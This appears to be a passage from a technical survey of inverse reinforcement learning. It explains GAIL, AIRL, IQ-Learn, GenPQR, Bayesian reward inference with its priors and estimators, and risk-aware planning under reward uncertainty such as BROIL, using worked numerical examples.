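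Neither exact matching nor linear features work well in a large environment. A few trajectories cover only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, so an exact match would forbid everything the expert happened not to do. With linear features, someone must again choose the features. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead uses a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

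In practice, GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy π. The other is a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H is the policy's entropy. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
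2. Adjust the discriminator to tell these records from the demonstrations more accurately.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward or cost. The cost of each pair is log D(s, a).

If the learner goes left from the corridor three times as often as the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 for that pair, and the cost is −0.29. For a pair that is three times as common in the demonstrations as in the learner's behaviour, the output is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. Minimising the cost therefore moves the policy towards the expert's behaviour. The third step limits how far the policy can change in one round because the estimates are noisy.

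GAIL returns only a policy. Fu and colleagues say its discriminator cannot serve as a reward because, once the imitation is perfect, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid robot, GAIL reached expert performance with every dataset size they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of expert performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward.

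Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it would also yield a reward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, uses

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

This discriminator gives the probability that a step came from the expert, the reverse of GAIL's. The rounds are otherwise similar to GAIL's. In step 3 the policy maximises log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, a reward plus an entropy bonus.

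When training succeeds, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. Without the second line of the formula, AIRL would return only this log-policy as its reward. The terms in h have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward.

Fu and colleagues proved that this separation works, with g equal to the true reward plus a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and chains of links connect its states, as in the result of Cao and colleagues described above. In a test with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while a version that let g depend on the action recovered a shaped reward.

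Restricting the reward to states can hurt imitation. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated running robot, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840, GAIL scored 1,643, and state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with the expert's 1,811. Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between GAIL and unrestricted AIRL across four tasks.

Sun and van der Schaar describe the two methods as minimising different divergences, which matters when the policy cannot match the expert perfectly. AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises the learner for doing things the expert rarely does. The forward divergence, used in FAIRL, heavily penalises it for leaving out things the expert does. If the expert is the driver who passes an obstacle on either side, a limited policy trained with the reverse divergence would tend to settle on one side, while the forward divergence would push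 it to cover both.

### IQ-Learn

Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this by learning a single function Q(s, a), from which they compute both a policy and a reward:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The last line is the Bellman equation for an entropy-regularised expert, solved for the reward. Every Q therefore comes with exactly one reward, and with a policy that is already optimal for it, so the algorithm has no separate planning problem to solve. It maximises

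J(Q) = E_expert[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

where s₀ is the starting state. The first term favours high rewards for what the expert did. The second subtracts the best value achievable from the start, which stops the reward from rising everywhere. The function φ sets the penalty on rewards, and a common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), with a positive number α.

When φ(x) = x, there is no penalty, and this objective reduces to that of behavioural cloning. Averaged over the expert's discounted visits, V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)V(s₀), because the later terms cancel. The objective is then the average of Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals log π(a | s). With the quadratic φ, IQ-Learn maximises the cloning objective minus a penalty on the squared rewards along the expert's path. The penalty makes the objective depend on the transition probabilities and resolves the ambiguity by favouring small rewards.

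When there are only a few discrete actions, training repeats gradient steps on J. When actions are continuous, the sum in V is too hard to compute, so training alternates these steps with updates to a separate policy network. The algorithm can use the demonstrations alone or add data that the learner collects by acting in the environment.

Given one demonstration of the simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. GAIL's low score is compatible with the 2016 result because Garg and colleagues used a single demonstration and their own set-up. It shows how GAIL performs with very little data more than what it can achieve. With 20 demonstrations per game, IQ-Learn reached expert level on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout.

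Garg and colleagues' method inferred rewards that had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones on a simulated hopping robot. This is strong evidence, but only for that task in that environment. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred rewards depend on the environment's transitions, so one cannot simply reuse them where the transitions differ.

### IRL by classification and regression

AIRL and IQ-Learn fit a policy and choose a reward in the same training process. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the two, so that the analyst has to state openly which reward to choose. The method, now called GenPQR, makes these assumptions:

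- The expert is entropy-regularised, with a known amount of randomness and a known discount factor.
- The expert takes every action with some positive probability in every state.
- The data include the next state after each action, and they cover the states and actions that the calculation needs.
- In each state, the analyst can specify the average reward g(s) under some chosen distribution μ over actions.

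The last assumption is called a normalisation. The simplest example is setting the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero. Economists have long used this convention.

The first step is classification. Any method that predicts the probability of each action will do, including behavioural cloning. The logarithm of these probabilities is already a reward that explains the behaviour, as the previous section showed, but it usually violates the normalisation. The second step therefore solves a linear equation:

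Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The analyst does not need to know P. Starting from Q = 0, one computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition, using the next state that actually occurred, and fits a regression to the results. Repeating this several times brings Q close to the solution. The reward is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s)

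Suppose a new, less consistent operator goes right with probability 2/3 in the storeroom, 4/5 in the corridor and 2/3 in the bay. With a discount factor of 0.5 and an entropy weight of 1, the three rewards in the table explain this behaviour equally well.

| Room | Logarithm of the policy (left, right) | Reward that depends only on the room | Reward with left fixed at zero (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
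| Storeroom | −1.10, −0.41 | 0 | 0, 0.44 |
| Corridor | −1.61, −0.22 | 0.88 | 0, 1.26 |
| Bay | −1.10, −0.41 | 2.08 | 0, 0.82 |

AIRL's state-only version is meant to recover the reward in the middle column, where the operator likes the bay. GenPQR with "left" as the reference action gives the reward in the last column, where the operator likes going right. If an engineer rewired the controls so that "left" moved the robot right, these two rewards would lead to opposite behaviour, so someone has to know which normalisation is true.

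*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all these rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. So an analyst who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can stop after the classification step.

The experiments used simulated data with five actions, one of which had a known reward of zero. The table shows results for 1,000 trajectories of ten steps, averaged over 100 repetitions. DeepPQR, a 2020 predecessor, requires a fixed reference action and learns that action's values only from the times the expert took it.

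| Method | Mean squared error of the reward | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, cloned policy, neural network regression | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, AIRL policy, neural network regression | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR, cloned policy, boosted trees regression | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
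| Logarithm of the policy | 3.40 | 0.37 |

Two of these rows show that the regression method can matter more than the choice between GenPQR and DeepPQR. GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR grew with the number of actions, because the reference action became rarer. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The simulated expert followed the assumed model exactly and the normalisation assumption was correct, so the results show how accurately each method estimates a reward when GenPQR's assumptions hold. AIRL's poor score is unsurprising because a state-only reward cannot represent the true reward, which depended on the action.

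The normalisation can also come from data. A hospital might have one dataset that records treatments without outcomes and another that records outcomes without treatments. If the same kind of doctors produced both, the average outcome for each type of patient gives g(s), with μ equal to the doctors' policy. In a simulation of this set-up with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of outcome data reduced GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21.

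The method works worst with very consistent experts. If the expert takes an action only once in 10,000 visits to a state, the logarithm of that action's probability is hard to estimate, and the error carries over into the reward. The experiments limited this problem by raising every estimated probability below 0.01 to 0.01. If the expert never makes a mistake, the logarithm of a mistake's probability is infinite and the method does not apply.

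## Inferring a probability distribution over rewards

Each method in the previous section has a rule for picking one answer from the many that fit the demonstrations. Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidates and computes how probable each one is. For a reward function R and demonstrations D, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

The prior P(R) is how plausible R was before the demonstrations. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that an expert with reward R would have acted as the demonstrations show. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The analyst therefore has to supply a prior and a model of the expert.

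### The likelihood and the rationality coefficient

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise the reward and follows the same policy throughout the recording. Under the second assumption, the probability of each action depends only on the current state, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its actions. For a single action, they use the Boltzmann model introduced earlier:

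P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q is the optimal Q-value under the candidate reward R, and the sum is over the actions available in s. This exponential form is also called a softmax.

The rationality coefficient β determines how much an action reveals about the reward. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than the only alternative. With β = 0 the expert takes it half the time, with β = 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. If β is 0, the demonstrations contain no information about the reward, so the posterior equals the prior. If β is large, a few actions can almost rule out a candidate reward, so an analyst who sets β too high will be too confident.

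Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a fixed number. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, instead give β a gamma prior and infer it together with the reward. β can be inferred only to the extent that something else fixes the scale of the reward, because the actions depend on the product of β and the reward. For example, if a driver takes the road 73 times out of 100, then under a candidate reward that makes the road worth exactly 1 more than the grass, β is probably close to 1.

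Few people have an intuition for the right value of β. In the companion paper *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) place a prior on how close the expert's policy is to optimal, which they consider more natural to specify.

### Road, grass and gravel

An analyst watches a driver choose between road and grass three times, and the driver takes the road every time. Each choice is a complete one-step task, so the Q-value of a surface is its reward. The analyst sets β = 1 and considers three reward functions. Under H1 the driver likes gravel even more than road, under H2 gravel would wreck the vehicle, and under H3 the driver prefers grass.

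| | Road | Grass | Gravel | Prior | Likelihood of the three choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.391 | 0.556 |
| H2 | 1 | 0 | −8 | 0.35 | 0.391 | 0.432 |
| H3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

Under H1 and H2, the driver takes the road with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the cube of this is 0.391. Under H3 the probability is about 0.27, and its cube is 0.019. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.176, 0.137 and 0.004, and dividing these by their sum gives the posterior.

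Now the vehicle reaches a place where it can also drive on gravel. The MAP estimate is H1, which gives gravel the highest reward, so a planner using it drives onto the gravel. The posterior mean weights the three reward functions by their probabilities. It gives road a reward of about 0.99, grass 0.01 and gravel −2.3, so a planner using it stays on the road. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the posterior mean minimizes expected policy loss. A policy learned by behavioural cloning has no data on gravel.

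More choices between road and grass would soon eliminate H3, but they would never change the ratio of H1 to H2, which stays at 45 to 35 because both predict the same behaviour in those choices. Their probabilities would settle at 0.5625 and 0.4375, entirely because of the prior. A single choice of road over gravel would lower the probability of H1 to about 0.25 and raise that of H2 to about 0.74, and the MAP estimate would then avoid gravel too.

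### The missing denominator

The denominator of the softmax depends on the reward function, because different rewards give different Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir include it when they write the probability of a single action, but in the posterior they treat it as a constant. That leaves

P(R | D) ∝ exp(β Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) P(R)

where the sum runs over the recorded state-action pairs. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this choice "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They write the softmax in full, as do Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2011.

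The simplification makes no difference to the table above, since the denominator is e + 1 under all three hypotheses. It matters if the analyst adds a fourth candidate that gives every surface a reward of 5. The driver would then be indifferent between surfaces, so the full softmax gives the three choices a likelihood of 1/8. Without the denominator, this candidate scores e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, while H1 scores e³, or about 20. The simplified formula thus favours rewards that are high everywhere, and only the prior or a limit on the size of rewards counteracts this.

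### Choosing a prior

With only three candidates, an analyst can assign a probability to each. In most problems the reward can take any value in each state, so the prior is a probability density. Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating the states as independent unless there is a reason to do otherwise, and offer four densities for the reward r in a single state:

| Prior | Density | Suitable when |
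|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant between −R_max and R_max | The analyst knows only the range |
| Gaussian | ∝ exp(−r² / 2σ²) | Most rewards are small |
| Laplacian | ∝ exp(−\|r\| / b) | Most rewards are near zero and a few may be large |
| Beta | ∝ 1 / √(x(1 − x)), with x = r / R_max | Most rewards are near one end of the range |

The Gaussian and Laplacian priors differ mainly in how strongly they penalize large rewards. With σ = 1, a Gaussian prior makes a reward of 4 about 1,800 times less plausible than a reward of 1, while a Laplacian prior with b = 1 makes it only 20 times less plausible.

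Ramachandran and Amir intend the Beta prior for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. However, their density is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. An analyst who expects only a few goals would need a version skewed toward low rewards.

Sometimes the rewards of different states are related. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. They express this with an Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets:

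P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. The number H shifts rewards up or down overall, while J controls how strongly neighbours resemble each other. Suppose rewards are either 1 or −1, H is 0 and J is −0.5. Then two neighbours with equal rewards contribute a factor of e^0.5 and two with opposite rewards contribute e^−0.5, so agreement is e ≈ 2.7 times as plausible as disagreement.

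In their 2007 tests on generated adventure games, the Ising prior gave significantly smaller reward errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors. The demonstrations gave no information about many of the states, and with the Ising prior, evidence about one state's reward also affected the estimates for neighbouring states.

### Earlier methods as MAP estimates

Taking logarithms turns the posterior into a sum:

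log P(R | D) = log P(D | R) + log P(R) + a constant

The MAP estimate is the reward that maximises this sum. Many methods not designed as Bayesian also maximise a sum of two terms, one for how well the reward fits the demonstrations and one for how desirable the reward is in itself. Ng and Russell's linear programme, for example, maximises the margins minus λ Σ |R(s)|. The logarithm of a Laplacian prior contains the same kind of penalty, since it equals −Σ |R(s)| / b plus a constant. This explains Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that, for an optimal and fully known policy, the programme returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior.

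Seen this way, λ describes the analyst's prior beliefs. In the storeroom example of the previous section, raising λ changed the storeroom's inferred reward from −10 to 0 and finally made every reward zero. Each increase narrowed the prior around zero, until the prior outweighed the demonstrations.

Choi and Kim extended the result to other methods by replacing the softmax likelihood with a more general one, proportional to exp(βf), where f is whatever measure of fit a method uses. They showed that each of the following methods computes a MAP estimate:

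| Method | Measure of fit f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories | The expert's estimated value minus the best achievable value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning (2006), without its loss function | The same difference, sometimes squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method (2008) | The learner's total minus the expert's, for the feature on which the learner compares worst | Uniform |
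| Policy matching (2007) | Minus the squared difference between the expert's action frequencies and those the reward implies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL (2008) | The log-probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

A uniform prior adds nothing to the sum, so four of these five methods rely on the measure of fit alone, which can fail to rule out a degenerate reward. In the first row, a reward of zero everywhere makes both values zero, and the difference between them normally cannot exceed zero, so this reward fits as well as any other.

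The equivalence concerns the answer a method returns. A MAP estimate gives the location of the posterior's highest peak, but not the posterior's width or the location of any other peaks. In the Sunday commute example, the estimate is the same for ten trips as for 10,000. In the gravel example, the estimate is H1 whether H1's probability is 0.556 or 0.999.

### The peak or the mean

If an analyst needs a single reward, Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean or the median of the posterior. They argue that posteriors in IRL usually have several peaks, so the highest peak may represent the posterior poorly. They illustrate this with an expert who keeps returning to a state whose best action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour.

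Choi and Kim argue for the MAP estimate over the posterior mean. The mean averages over all rewards, including the infinitely many that do not fit the demonstrations, so it may not fit them either. Their example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, which makes the first action optimal everywhere. The analyst sees the optimal action in every state and has to infer the rewards at the two ends. The policy for the MAP reward is correct, but the policy for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action at the left end.

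However, the set-up favours the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim use Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards, with a variance of 1, and also require both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. These limits cut off more than half of each Gaussian. The peak of the prior stays at the true values of 0.1 and 1, but its mean moves to about 0.47 and 0.54. An expert with those mean rewards would prefer to stay at the left end. The example therefore shows that a mean can be misleading when there is little data and the prior is lopsided, but it doesn't show that the MAP estimate is better in general.

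In 2011, Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on simulated grids, using the same likelihood and ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution and tried both that distribution and a uniform one as the prior. The reward error is the distance between the true and estimated weights, and the value loss is how much worse the learned policy performs than the expert's.

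| Unknown weights | Prior | Reward error, mean | Reward error, MAP | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
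| 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim conclude that the MAP estimate was consistently better than the mean on both reward error and value loss. This is true with the Gaussian prior, though the differences are mostly small. With the uniform prior, the mean had the smaller reward error in all four cases but the larger value loss in three of them.

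The choice of prior affected the reward error far more than the choice between mean and MAP did. The correct prior reduced the error by a factor of about four to seven. With 36 weights, guessing zero for every weight would have given an error of about 1.9, less than the error of either estimate under the uniform prior. But the correct prior did not reliably improve the policy, and in two cases out of four it raised the value loss of the posterior mean. A bad prior can therefore produce a badly wrong reward and still lead to a reasonable policy in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

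In a second test, on a simulated racetrack, the MAP and posterior mean estimates of a fast driver's reward were very similar. But the policy for the MAP estimate reached the goal in about 25 steps on average, compared with 33 for the posterior mean and 20 for the driver. For a slow driver, the policies for both estimates matched the driver's.

### Tests with imperfect experts

Ramachandran and Amir's main experiment, from 2007, tested whether the approach works when the expert makes mistakes. They generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian. They created two kinds of imperfect expert. One learned by trial and error, but only until its policy was reasonably close to optimal. The other looked slightly fewer steps ahead than it needed to.

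Ramachandran and Amir tested the Bayesian method with a uniform prior and the simplified likelihood. It returned the mean of the rewards that its sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, drew from the posterior. They reported substantially lower reward error and policy loss than with Ng and Russell's algorithm. The method tolerated some error in both of its assumptions, since neither expert chose its actions by a softmax and the rewards came from a Gaussian, not the uniform prior. However, the only comparison was with Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes an expert who makes no mistakes.

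They also checked the posterior itself in an MDP with 16 states, by plotting samples from it beside the randomly generated rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. The two sets of points looked very similar. This check is more relevant to the case for inferring a distribution than the error of the mean is, but it covers only two states of one small problem.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success with the 2007 method when they tested it in 2011 on 100 random MDPs and 100 random mazes. They used a simpler sampling algorithm and started from Ng and Russell's solution. The method improved on that solution consistently but only slightly, and on average it did not outperform the demonstrator. They suspected that the method's very restrictive prior was the cause.

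Their own method, with the full softmax and an unknown β, consistently outperformed the demonstrator, which is possible because the model treats occasional bad actions as slips. For example, a driver with β = 1 who values the road at 1 and the grass at 0 takes the grass 27 per cent of the time and gets an average reward of 0.73. A learner that infers these rewards and always takes the road gets 1. However, the simulated demonstrators followed exactly the softmax model that the method assumed, which worked in its favour.

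### Is a uniform prior neutral?

Critics of Bayesian methods often object that the prior is arbitrary. The MAP equivalences partly answer this objection by showing that methods without an explicit prior involve a similar choice, in their penalties and measures of fit. But the equivalences do not justify any particular prior. An analyst who knows nothing about the reward might use a uniform prior, which treats all rewards alike, to try to avoid an arbitrary choice.

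Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards implies a non-uniform prior over policies. Their example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the second state, where both actions keep it. Four policies always take the same action in a given state. The four rewards have independent uniform priors between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is close to 1.

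Staying in the first state is optimal only if its reward is higher than both of the rewards available in the second. The three rewards are equally likely to be the highest, so staying is optimal with probability 1/3. The two policies that stay differ only in what they would do in the second state, and they split this probability equally, at 1/6 each. Each of the two policies that leave is optimal with probability 1/3. Before seeing any demonstrations, the analyst therefore believes that the expert is twice as likely to leave as to stay.

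Something similar happens with experts who act randomly. Lazzati and Metelli consider an entropy-regularised expert choosing between two actions in a single state. The uniform prior gives about 1.5 times as much weight to a policy that chooses the actions equally often as to one that chooses one action a third of the time and the other two-thirds.

Whether this is a defect depends on whether the analyst wants to be neutral about rewards or about policies. The second state offers two chances of a good reward, so an expert with random preferences would leave more often. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that, for optimal experts, the bias disappears on average if the transition probabilities are random too. They think someone with no prior knowledge should consider every policy equally likely, and in this example no prior can be uniform over both rewards and policies.

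### A prior that treats policies equally

Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that are neutral about policies. They write each reward in terms of the values it produces:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a)

V(s) is the optimal value of state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in that state, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The usual uniform prior limits the size of the rewards, while the new priors limit the size of V and A and give equal weight to all rewards within those limits. For optimal experts, the limit on V also varies with the policy, because converting values into rewards enlarges the set of possibilities more for some policies than for others. This gives each policy in the two-state example a probability of exactly 1/4. For experts who act randomly, the result covers all policies that take every action with at least a minimum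 probability.

These priors make it possible to calculate the average of all the rewards that fit an expert's policy, called the centroid, without any sampling. Positive and negative values of V(s) are equally likely, so the terms in V, which have the same form as potential-based shaping, average to zero. Only the advantages remain. After rescaling, the centroids are:

| Model of the expert | Average reward for action a in state s |
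|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others; in states the expert never visits, 1 divided by the number of actions |
| Entropy-regularised | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a \| s) minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability |

The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state. For the robot operator with β = 0.4, the Boltzmann formula gives a reward of 0 for going right in every room, and a reward for going left of −1 in the storeroom, −3 in the corridor and −2 in the charging bay. Actions that the operator chose less often have lower rewards.

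Planning with such a reward amounts to imitation. The commuter chose the motorway on 46 mornings out of 50, so the centroid gives the motorway a reward of 0 and the back road a reward of log(0.08/0.92), or about −2.4. Neither number accounts for traffic. When roadworks make jams more common, a planner using these rewards stays on the motorway, while the commuter would switch. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational expert who visits every state, the centroid leads to the old environment's optimal policy in any new environment without additional constraints.

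The main reason for learning a reward is to adapt when the environment changes. This result means that an analyst who averages over every reward that fits, with no preference among policies, loses that ability. The planner switches to the back road only if the analyst makes a further assumption, such as that the reward depends only on minutes.

The centroid can still do things that a cloned policy cannot. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on 10-by-10 grids in which they knew the expert's policy exactly. They reversed the direction of the controls and sometimes placed cells off limits. With the centroid as its reward, the planner repeated the expert's actions where it could, moved towards cells the expert had visited if it started outside them, and obeyed the restrictions. The resulting policy was much like one they had computed to match how often the expert took each action in each state,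 except that it treated all the visited cells as equally important. A cloned policy that acted at random in unvisited cells often behaved meaninglessly. Planning with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set produced behaviour almost unrelated to the expert's.

The comparisons are visual, and the method currently works only for problems small enough to list every state. The new priors are neutral only in the environment the analyst builds them for. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a prior that gives two policies equal probability in one environment can give them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in another.

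No prior is neutral in every respect, so it is useful to check whether a decision changes under other reasonable priors. In the gravel example, swapping the prior probabilities of H1 and H2 would reverse the decision of a planner that uses the MAP estimate. A planner that uses the posterior mean would drive onto the gravel only if H1 were more than nine times as probable as H2. Two analysts with different priors can still agree to stay on the road, as long as neither is that confident that gravel is safe.

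## Choosing and checking a policy when the reward is uncertain

The simplest way for a robot to turn a posterior over reward functions into a policy is to plan with the posterior mean. This is also the best way if only the average return matters.

### Why the mean is enough for maximising expected return

Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007. For a fixed policy π, the values of the states are V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, as in the derivation of Ng and Russell's condition. The matrix depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. The value of each state is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

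E[V^π(R)] = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ E[R] = V^π(E[R])

Write V*(R) for the value of the best policy under R. The expected policy loss is then

E[V*(R)] − V^π(E[R])

The first term does not depend on the robot's policy, so minimising the expected loss means maximising the second term. The optimal policy for the mean reward does this. That policy is best from every starting state, so it also minimises the expected sum of the losses over all states.

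Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every p-norm of the losses, but their argument only covers the plain sum (p = 1). Suppose candidates A and B are equally likely, and a task has two separate starting states. In the first state, the robot chooses between an action that loses 1 only if A is true and one that loses 1.1 only if B is true. In the second, it chooses between an action that loses 1 only if B is true and one that loses 1.1 only if A is true. Maximizing the mean reward selects the two actions that lose 1, so the Euclidean norm (p = 2) of the losses is 1 whichever candidate is true. Choosing the two actions that lose only under A gives a norm of about 1.49 if A is true and 0 if B is true, for an average of 0.74.

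An agent that maximises expected return and learns nothing more about the reward needs only the mean of the reward distribution, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. This holds even if the transition probabilities change, since the value is still linear in the reward but with different weights. Lazzati and Metelli's reward centroid relies on the same property.

The mean reward is not enough to plan with when the agent can learn more about the true reward. In a new version of the gravel example, road is worth 1 and gravel is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1. Gravel's mean is 1.9, so a vehicle that has to choose now should take the gravel. If it could find out the true reward first, it would take the gravel when that is worth 3 and the road otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The information is worth 2.8 − 1.9 = 0.9, which nobody could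 work out from the mean reward alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses an agent that someone will correct later. Until then, the value of its policy is a trade-off between the average reward and how well the agent could still do from the state it has reached, averaged over the candidate rewards.

### The scale of each candidate

The mean also depends on how each candidate reward is scaled. Multiplying the pessimistic candidate by 3 makes road worth 3 and gravel −24. An optimal driver would behave the same under either version, but the mean is now 1.2 for road and 0.3 for gravel, so the planner switches to the road. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that adds up the values from several moral theories, weighted by its confidence in each theory. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's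 are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight.

A Boltzmann model with a known β fixes the reward's scale. Otherwise the analyst needs a convention, such as making the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, and the choice can affect the decision. With the original numbers, the mean favours the road once the probability of the pessimistic candidate exceeds about 0.18. Rescaling both candidates by this convention raises that threshold to 0.33.

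### Guarding against the worst cases

Gravel's average return of 1.9 may not be good enough if −8 means a wrecked vehicle. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this danger as the average return over the worst part of the posterior. If that part is the worst 10 per cent, CVaR is −8 for gravel and 1 for road. Value at risk is the return at the edge of the worst part. For gravel it is 3, because exactly 90 per cent of the posterior gives a return of 3, so it does not reflect the danger.

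Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the mean and the CVaR. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where the user sets λ between 0 and 1. Gravel scores 1.9λ − 8(1 − λ), and road scores 1 for any λ, so gravel wins only if λ is above about 0.91. The size of the tail matters too. Half of the worst 20 per cent of cases have a return of −8 and half a return of 3, so the CVaR is −2.5 and gravel wins above about 0.80.

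The analyst cannot average the worst cases into a single reward in advance, because which candidates belong to the tail depends on the policy. BROIL instead works with reward functions r₁, …, r_N sampled from the posterior, with probabilities pᵢ. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure u, as GAIL does, so that the return under rᵢ is the product rᵢ · u. The CVaR of the return is then the largest value, over all numbers σ, of

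σ − (1 / (1 − α)) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − rᵢ · u)

where 1 − α is the size of the tail. For gravel, σ = 3 gives 3 − 10 × 0.1 × 11 = −8. This formula turns the whole problem into a linear programme in u and σ. Its constraints require the visits to each state to match the chances of starting there and of arriving from other states. The best policy takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Maximising the value at risk is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

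### Comparison with worst-case planning

A more cautious alternative is to plan for the worst reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) infers a posterior over rewards from a designer's reward function, then plans for the worst of the rewards sampled from it. The paper notes that planning for the average would waste the information about uncertainty.

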